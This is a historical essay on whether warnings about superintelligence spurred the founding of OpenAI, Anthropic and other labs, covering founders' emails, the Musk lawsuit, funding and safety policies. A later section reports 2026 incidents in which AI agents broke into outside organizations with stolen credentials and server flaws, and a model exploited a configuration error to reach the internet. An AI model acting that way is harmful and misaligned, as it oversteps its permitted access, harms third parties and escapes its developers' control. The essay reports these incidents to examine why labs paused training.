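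The comparison is a little unfair, since investors in late 2012 were paying for a company with two years of work behind it. A new company would have had only its founders and their plan, and it would soon have been competing with Google and Facebook for researchers. Without the Summit and Thiel's money, DeepMind would still more likely have started two or three years later than not at all. That delay could have affected the founding of OpenAI, because its founders were reacting to a DeepMind that Google already owned and that seemed well ahead of everyone else.

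## Did the warnings of 2014 and 2015 lead to the founding of OpenAI?

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit lab that would compete with it. In between, warnings about superintelligence reached far more people than before. The timing is therefore consistent with either the warnings or Google's purchase having led to OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since made public many of the founders' emails. The emails show fairly clearly what the founders feared, but less clearly what each would have done without that fear.

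### The warnings

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014. According to The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, he argued that AI may well destroy humanity if people are unprepared. He wanted researchers to work out how to control a superintelligent machine before anyone built one. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", alongside warnings from Hawking, Bill Gates and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who spoke of "species-ending problems".

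In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people who worried about AI together at a conference in Puerto Rico. In an open letter that month, signers including Musk and DeepMind's three founders asked for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial as it grew more capable, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Musk gave $10 million for such research.

In 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. That year, in his post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill every human in the universe. He had meant to write only about what to do, but after showing drafts to a few people he decided he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. In the second part he called for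 regulation.

None of these people recommended starting a new lab. Musk at first did roughly what the letter's signers wanted by giving $10 million to safety research. But within five months he was discussing how to build AGI before Google did.

### Altman's proposal

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the message from the court record. Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought it could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world, while the staff would earn what people earn at a successful start-up. Musk replied two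 hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

This is the argument for joining the race, but Altman left out its most important premise, that his project would be more careful than Google's. He said only that it would not be Google's. He also gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable. That would have been hard to show in 2015, when very few companies besides DeepMind were openly trying to build AGI and Altman had just been calling for regulation. He may have had reasons that he did not put in a short email.

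On 24 June 2015, Altman proposed that the mission should be to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, because a future in which many people shared power seemed safest to him. He also wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He suggested starting with seven to ten people under a committee of five: himself, Musk, Gates, and the internet billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers could become rich, but their reward would not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to everything. The goal of being first made the project a race from the beginning, since a lab that only wanted to study safety would not have needed to beat anyone.

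The same email suggests that Altman put the lab ahead of regulation. He and Musk had been discussing a public letter on regulation, and Altman now wanted to hold it back until the lab was under way. If he had been driven mainly by fear, he would have had some reason to send the letter at once. But he may have thought that governments would listen more closely to someone who was building the technology.

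By November the founders were planning safeguards. In an email OpenAI has published, Altman said the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Brockman hoped they could enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. The founders also wanted to look like a serious rival. Musk thought the $100 million they meant to announce would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He eventually gave $38 million (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

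OpenAI and DeepMind were bidding against each other for researchers even before OpenAI was made public. On 11 December, hours before the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

### Fear of whoever controls AGI

Once OpenAI was running, its founders worried a lot about who would own AGI. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He may have meant Hassabis's plan for a single project. The plan was intended to prevent a race, but it may have given Musk a reason to start one.

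In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but told him that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator himself.

An AGI dictatorship is possible only if the AGI obeys the dictator, so in these emails the founders were responding to the strategic-advantage message. If they had believed that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would have cared little whether Hassabis or Musk built it first. In the race models' terms, their enmity toward DeepMind was high.

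OpenAI's founders knew the argument about losing control of AI. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the published version wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous, and referred him to an essay that had appeared on Alexander's blog six days after OpenAI's announcement. Sutskever replied that the essay concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes superintelligent very quickly. He accepted that openness could then help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI, and concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. Musk agreed. The founders responded to the warning by planning to publish less later on, but they did not stop building.

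Musk also thought he had little time. In February 2016 he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. The physicists who feared a German bomb reasoned in much the same way, and they ended up racing a program that had stalled.

In July 2017 Musk identified China as a second rival. He sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should change from a nonprofit to a for-profit and later become a government project, but he didn't give a date for that last step.

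### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a simpler explanation in April 2026, when his lawsuit came to trial in Oakland. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page, he said, answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and accused him of caring more about humans than about machines (Geo News, *Elon Musk warns of 'apocalyptic' AI risks in OpenAI trial*).

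Musk had told much the same story in a television interview in 2023, before he sued, so he did not invent it for the trial. But it is hard to fit into the sequence of events. In court he dated the conversation to 2015, while his biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. Other accounts place it at one of Musk's birthday parties. His birthday is 28 June, so a party in 2015 would probably have come after he agreed to Altman's plan on 24 June.

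If Page made the remark in 2013, Musk was worried about Google before Bostrom's book appeared. If he made it in the summer of 2015, it came too late to explain why Musk welcomed Altman's proposal in May. The two men used to talk about AI late into the night at Page's house, so they may have had the same argument several times, and Musk may have summed up a long disagreement by recounting a single insult.

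Musk gave a broader reason much closer to OpenAI's founding. In April 2016 a journalist asked for his response to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote that no one company or person should control the power of AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He didn't mention Page, but Page's attitude could have convinced him that Google in particular should not have that power.

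### What the trial added

Altman testified on 12 May that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions, according to Fortune (2026). He had told his co-founders the same thing in an email quoted by Courthouse News. He also said that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

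Musk and Altman each gave an account of the founding that suited his case. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity, so he needed the original purpose to be charitable. Altman had to justify refusing Musk control, which was easier if the purpose had always been to prevent one-man control. The 2015 emails partly support Altman, who was already proposing to spread the power that June. But in his first message he named a company, not a person, as the problem.

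KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom record two witnesses' accounts of how Musk's fear affected his attitude to safety. In February 2018, Musk told the staff that he was leaving to work on AGI elsewhere. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, thought Musk wanted to build it very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman recalled Musk saying that catching up was the most important thing, and that there was no point in the sheep focusing on safety if the wolves did not.

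The race models predict this behavior from a competitor with high enmity that has fallen behind. Both witnesses had reasons to make Musk look bad, since Brockman was a defendant with a stake of about $30 billion in OpenAI, and Achiam had a stake worth more than $50 million. But their testimony matches an email that OpenAI's lawyer read to the jury, in which Musk called Tesla the only path to a "counterweight to Google".

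On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He did not file until 2024. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He was right that the court had not decided the merits, so the verdict doesn't help to settle why anyone founded OpenAI.

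### Whose decision did the warnings change?

Google's purchase of DeepMind and the warnings about superintelligence most likely led to OpenAI's founding together, because anyone who had read about superintelligence had more reason to mind who owned DeepMind. The purchase might have been alarming enough by itself, since DeepMind had built a program that taught itself to play Atari video games and Google had more computing power than almost anyone. A technology investor could also have wanted a competitor for ordinary business reasons, but those don't explain the fear of a dictatorship. To fear that, the founders had to believe that DeepMind might succeed and that success would bring enormous power, as writers on superintelligence had argued for years. The founders could have picked up part of this belief without any warning, because enthusiasts such as Kurzweil also expected machines to surpass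 people.

Ambition is harder to rule out as a motive. Someone who only wanted AI to be safe might have tried to improve DeepMind from within, or kept funding safety research. In his emails of May and June, Altman went straight from the premise that AI is unstoppable to proposing a new lab with himself and Musk among its governors. Even if Page had been more tactful, people who wanted to do the most important thing in the world, and believed they would do it better than anyone else, could have found some other fault with Google.

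In February 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, Altman published an enthusiastic blog post that named AI as a trend people were probably ignoring. Earlier warnings may still have influenced him, since he later credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI. But he already found AI exciting and his job was to fund new companies, so he would probably have backed some kind of AI project within a few years anyway. In September 2017, after working with him for two years, his co-founders Sutskever and Brockman still could not tell what drove him. They asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals, and complained that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed.

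The warnings may therefore have influenced what kind of lab Altman proposed more than whether he proposed one. By May 2015, Musk had called AI the greatest existential threat and had funded research on it. Fear of AI could have led Altman to propose a nonprofit that would keep AGI out of Google's hands, but the proposal was also a good way to get Musk's money.

Brockman and Sutskever joined a plan whose outline Altman and Musk had already agreed on. There is good evidence that Sutskever did not join for the money. He left Google despite a large offer to stay, and Brockman later said that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned there. Sutskever also had doubts about Musk. In a November 2015 text message quoted by KTVU, he said he expected the work to become very stressful and that with Musk paying for it, "it will be hard to stop". None of this proves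 that he feared what Google would do with AGI, since a scientist may accept lower pay for the chance to help lead a lab. He was already doing advanced AI research at Google and would presumably have continued, so at most the warnings moved him from one lab to another.

There is less evidence about the motives of Brockman, who left the payments company Stripe in 2015 and was free to start something new. His remark about humanity winning suggests that the mission attracted him, although he made it while discussing how to appeal to researchers. Musk's lawyers read out a line about making $1 billion from Brockman's journal of August 2017. By then the founders were discussing a for-profit company, so the line is poor evidence of why he joined a nonprofit two years earlier.

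The warnings most plausibly changed Musk's decision. He already ran Tesla and SpaceX, and he gave his money to a nonprofit that could not pay him a return. He had been talking about the danger in public for more than a year, and in private he described DeepMind as a threat to the world, not to his businesses. It is hard to believe he would have funded an AGI lab in 2015 if he had never heard of superintelligence. His later demand for control shows he was also ambitious, but he already had other outlets for that. Bostrom's book may only have strengthened a fear he already had, particularly if he quarreled with Page in 2013. In that case, his fear came from people who had made the same arguments earlier.

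Musk's decision mattered a great deal to OpenAI's founding. His promise let the founders announce ten times as much money as they had planned, just as DeepMind was trying to hire away their researchers. He also offered to call any recruit who was undecided. Brockman testified that Musk's name attracted some candidates and put others off. Altman might have opened a lab without him, but it would probably have been smaller, and he would have found it harder to keep his researchers from leaving for DeepMind.

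## Did founders and funders worried about safety add more competitors?

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, but by then it had another funder who worried about AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away much of Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, nearly as much as Musk gave in total. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Musk started xAI in 2023. People worried about AI clearly did add competitors, but it is harder to say whether they also made the race faster or more dangerous.

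### A board seat at OpenAI

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. According to the foundation's *OpenAI general support* (2017), it responded by proposing general support and a partnership, and it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, joined OpenAI's board and agreed to oversee safety and governance with one other director. The foundation's reasoning was a funder's version of the argument for joining the race. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

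Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI didn't add a competitor, since OpenAI already existed, but it may have strengthened one. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, but did not discuss in its published reasons whether general support would speed up that work. The grant was small compared with the billions OpenAI already expected to need. It may have mattered more as an endorsement, because researchers who worried about AI could take it as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work.

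Open Philanthropy also had close ties to the people it was funding. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but they probably made independent oversight harder.

One seat on the board was a poor safeguard, because even a majority of the board could not keep Altman out as chief executive. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, the directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and he was back within five days.

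### How safety research led to GPT-3

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medicine, and that by 2016 he was working on AI's risks. The journalist Karen Hao writes in her book on OpenAI that one of his teams used human feedback in 2017 to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. She says he wanted to try the method on a language model good enough to hold a real conversation about human values, but GPT-1, the first ancestor of ChatGPT, was too weak. So he and Alec Radford, who had developed GPT-1, trained bigger models.

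Hao writes that this safety work followed a suggestion in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If so, the book helped speed up AI in a way that didn't depend on fear of a rival, because people who want to learn how to control advanced models need such models to practice on.

After GPT-2, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have a lead over its rivals and could spend the time on safety. For GPT-3, he wanted to use ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

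The plan depended on OpenAI keeping its lead, but the company gave much of it away. Amodei's team published its scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. It also published a paper on GPT-3, and in June 2020 OpenAI offered the model to businesses. According to Hao, DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their employers to do the same. Executives at those two companies mostly held back until ChatGPT came out.

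A critic writing on LessWrong calls Amodei and his colleagues "moderate accelerationists" and guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. The hesitation at Google and Meta is some evidence for this. But OpenAI had reasons besides fear to scale up. Hao reports that Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about larger models, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei, though probably later.

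Some people who worry about AI think the acceleration was good. If chips keep getting better while nobody builds large models, unused computing capacity builds up, which people call a hardware overhang, and whoever finally uses it can make a sudden and dangerous leap. Christiano believes avoiding this overhang did more good than all the extra safety research a slower five years would have allowed. He helped invent training on human feedback, so he is partly judging his own work. He also treats the supply of chips as fixed in advance, but the labs' demand led Nvidia to make more of them.

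### Why Amodei's group left

By the end of 2020 the group no longer trusted Altman. According to Hao, its members felt he had let them believe they had a say in the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided. She thinks they also wanted power of their own. The Amodeis took at least nine other employees with them when they left, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. The scaling laws the group had discovered gave them a reason to hurry. One of those who left told Hao that training would keep getting more expensive, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

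Anthropic's founders could have started an institute to study other people's models. But Anthropic (2021), in announcing its first funding, said it would build large systems that people could steer and understand, and Amodei described the aim as "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". He thinks the danger depends on how developers train and test their models, rather than being a fixed probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

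Amodei adds that careful building matters enormously when many groups can build powerful AI. In 2021 few groups could, and Anthropic added another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI might simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic did not mention such powers when it announced its funding in 2021, so he may have found this reason later.

### Who paid for Anthropic

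Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, joined Tallinn's $124 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2021. Tallinn doubts that the company needed his money. He has said that its founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but did not want investors who cared mainly about profit. He concedes that backers known for their concern about AI may have helped Anthropic recruit early on. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

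Tallinn has an interest in believing this, but it's plausible, since other people who left OpenAI to start companies also found investors. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-time contributor to LessWrong, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger. If Tallinn is right about the venture capitalists, Dai's refusal didn't reduce Anthropic's funding.

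The founders' preference still gave investors worried about AI an unusual role. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. Anthropic lists Tallinn as a returning investor in that round. People who feared AI paid for much of the company's growth before ChatGPT's release, and Amazon later invested $8 billion.

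### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk's second lab is harder to attribute to fear than his first. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter. He may have wanted a pause but expected not to get one. A pause would also have given his new company time to catch up. By 2023 he had lost control of OpenAI and had ordinary commercial reasons to want an AI company, so he might have started one even without fearing extinction.

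Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then regretted it. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the next month with two co-founders. They promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not rush them. They also promised to advance its abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Within about three months the company had raised $1 billion. A lab with no products still competes for researchers and chips, and its rivals can't see how close it is to superintelligence.

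Each of these labs came out of a quarrel. Musk and Altman did not trust Google with AGI, Amodei's group did not trust Altman, and later Musk and Sutskever did not trust him either. In the terms of the race models, their enmity was high because they knew one another. Each new lab also makes it easier to argue for joining the race, since a founder can point to one more competitor he considers careless.

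### From holding back to leading

Anthropic at first behaved much as its supporters had hoped. It trained a version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. This restraint probably cost the company a great deal, but it delayed the public arrival of such chatbots by a few months at most, because a rival was about to release one.

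By April 2023, Anthropic was telling investors that it would spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In the pitch, which TechCrunch obtained, it also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. Anthropic worried about races, but it was using this strategic-advantage message to raise money.

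Some supporters were surprised when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed it was the best model available. Moskovitz had reportedly believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, though employees said it had never made such a commitment. In *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that Anthropic had to be a serious company before others would adopt its safety standards, and that slightly better scores a year after GPT-4 would hardly speed up the race. That October, however, Anthropic became the first large lab to release a model that could operate a computer by itself.

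### What did working at the frontier buy?

There is some evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published policies of their own, although the British government had also been asking companies for them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So the pledge failed in the situation it was written for, when pausing would have let a rival get ahead.

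Anthropic has also used its influence to weaken regulation. In 2024 it lobbied against parts of a California safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state enforce rules before any harm occurred. Anthropic gave the amended bill lukewarm support, and the governor vetoed it.

Defenders of frontier labs also use the argument for joining the race to justify working at an existing lab. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character. The strength of this argument depends on what kind of work will solve alignment. If experiments on the latest models will solve it, having careful people at the frontier may be worth losing some months of preparation time. Those months matter more if alignment needs many years of theory. In either case, the argument supports joining an existing lab better than it supports founding another.

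Frontier labs produce credible warnings. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that Claude had broken into three organizations. Coxon's resignation post probably spread so far because he had trained the models he was warning about. But Hinton's warning was just as credible, and he came from Google, which would have had an AI lab anyway.

### The pauses of 2026

Claude's break-ins were part of a series of incidents that led to the first training pauses by large labs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. OpenAI's agents had already used stolen credentials and a previously unknown server flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted some of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic soon did the same, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following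 rogue agent hacks*.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company blocked internet access, used teams of agents to look for ways out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

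| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Claude broke into three organizations |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
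| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behavior |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Incidents explain most of these decisions better than one company's example does. Anthropic followed OpenAI in August, but each company had just discovered that its own models had attacked strangers, so each had its own reason to act. OpenAI paused first and later stopped more, although Amodei's group had left it because they thought it careless.

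Incidents alone may not be enough to make a company pause training, though. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, which Google disclosed only after a newspaper asked, and that Meta's Muse broke into another. Neither Google nor Meta seems to have paused training in response. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did pause, were founded by people who feared AI, and they employ many others who do. But DeepMind's founders had also warned about AI, so having worried founders doesn't guarantee a pause, at least once a larger company owns the lab. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may also have been more alarming.

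### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that leadership matters. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build a better one.

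Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and said the reason was to protect its models from theft. Any company would want to do that, even if its leaders had little fear of superintelligence. But false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. Tech Trenches also reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and gave up much of a several-month lead. That began before the summer's incidents came to light, so it is further evidence of restraint, though Anthropic could still use the model itself while holding back its release.

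The delay was also modest. Smaller experiments continued, and the 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. It also cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. At double speed, a company could stop all work for six weeks out of twelve and still make as much progress as it would have in twelve weeks at the original speed.

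No rival had announced a matching delay by early December. Altman and Brockman published an essay hours after Amodei's, proposing that the whole industry adopt shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Agreeing to this did not yet require OpenAI to give anything up.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Anthropic's steps but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Altman made much the same argument about Google in 2015.

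## Would companies have invested in deep learning without talk of AGI?

OpenAI and Anthropic have always depended on other companies' money, chips and research. Most of those companies invested in deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) to improve products they already sold. If they would have done so without any talk of AGI, the warnings could have sped up only part of what followed.

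### Speech, search and translation

Google began its Brain project in 2011. X, the experimental laboratory where the project started, says on its page *Brain* that the team wanted to get deep learning into everyday products much faster. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (2012), Dean and Ng described a network with more than a billion connections, when most networks had 1 to 10 million. It learned to recognize cats from unlabeled YouTube images. By August 2012 Google was adding deep learning to speech recognition on Android phones (Vanhoucke, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, 2012).

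Andrew Ng, who started Google Brain, also hoped to build machines that think like people. He had dreamed of this as a child, according to History of Data Science, but gave up the idea. He returned to it in 2006 after coming across a theory that human intelligence comes from a single algorithm. So this hope helped to start Google Brain, but there is no sign that fear of human-like machines played a part.

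AlexNet's success in 2012 led companies to compete for the few people who knew how to build such networks. That December, Geoffrey Hinton auctioned the company he had formed with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, the two students who built AlexNet with him. It had three employees and no product. Baidu, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google bid, and Google won with $44 million, according to a company blog by 3M. University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) names speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding as the likely uses of Hinton's research. DeepMind was the only bidder founded to build AGI, and the other three would presumably have bid without any talk of AGI.

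Facebook set up a deep learning group in September 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, to run it. Baidu later put Ng in charge of its research, as The Conversation reports. In 2015 large technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals, four times as much as in 2010, according to *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in The Economist. That figure covers all kinds of AI, not just deep learning, but few of these companies were talking publicly about AGI.

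Google also had an ordinary reason to design its own AI chips. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, recall that Google had considered special chips since 2006 but could run the few programs that needed them on spare computers, and "it's hard to improve on free". In 2013 someone calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centers to run the neural networks for speech recognition. Its engineers designed, built and installed a new chip in 15 months. DeepMind's AGI researchers later ran their Go-playing program, AlphaGo, on these chips, but it belonged to a group of programs that accounted for only 5% of the chips' use in July 2016.

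The design behind today's language models came from work on translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors than Google's previous system on several language pairs. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer relates all the words to one another at once, which lets many chips share the work. The paper presented the transformer as a way to translate better with less computing, and its best model was trained on eight chips in three and a half days. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors, named translation, search and accessibility as the transformer's uses at Google.

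A public company may have had reasons to describe its research modestly. Google hired Ray Kurzweil in these years, and Larry Page welcomed the idea of superintelligence, so some people there probably hoped for more than better voice search. But Google didn't need that hope to justify the spending. By 2017 commercial research had supplied the chips and the basic design that OpenAI would need, but it had not led any company to build one enormous model in the hope that it could do almost anything.

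### Google's purchase of DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which had no product either. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) put the price at more than $400 million. Others reported £400 million, then about $650 million, which is the figure people usually cite now.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had stayed at his university, thought Google bought DeepMind mainly for its staff, although the purchase looks like a bet on AGI. He estimated that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them. By that count, Google paid between $33 million and $54 million per expert. It had paid about $15 million for each of the three people in Hinton's company.

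Google may have paid more because it valued DeepMind's goal, but there are other explanations. Facebook had entered the market since Hinton's auction, and experts had become harder to get. DeepMind had also just published its Atari results, in which its program beat an expert human at three of seven games. MIT Technology Review wrote that such programs could improve search engines and help robots find their way around, and Google had bought several robotics companies the year before. Competition for staff may not fully explain the price, since earlier deep learning deals had been well below it, according to a blog post in Marginally Interesting (2014).

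Belief in AGI mattered more before Google bought DeepMind. DeepMind's founders and first investors were willing to fund years of research with no product in sight, which brought many experts together in one small company. Without them, Google would probably have hired some of the same people one at a time, and those researchers might have worked on speech or images.

The purchase also added to the fears that led to OpenAI. Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google because it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Yet Google had gathered much of that talent to improve its products.

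### Microsoft turns down an AGI project

OpenAI's early bet on scale is harder to explain as an ordinary business decision. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips so OpenAI could train a program to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. In August Altman asked for computing worth about $300 million at list prices. He told Nadella it would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI.

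Microsoft already supported OpenAI, but for publicity. Under a 2016 agreement, OpenAI got $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Microsoft hoped for a "halo effect" for its cloud service, Azure, according to a presentation quoted by GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. According to Windows Central, Jason Zander, who ran Azure, calculated that OpenAI's larger request would make sense only if it brought in at least $500 million in extra revenue. Microsoft turned it down, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

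Talk of AGI did not change the minds of Microsoft's executives. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes an email thread in which Nadella wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, replied that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had seen no immediate breakthrough. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon, speak badly of Azure and then share some big innovation with Microsoft's competitors.

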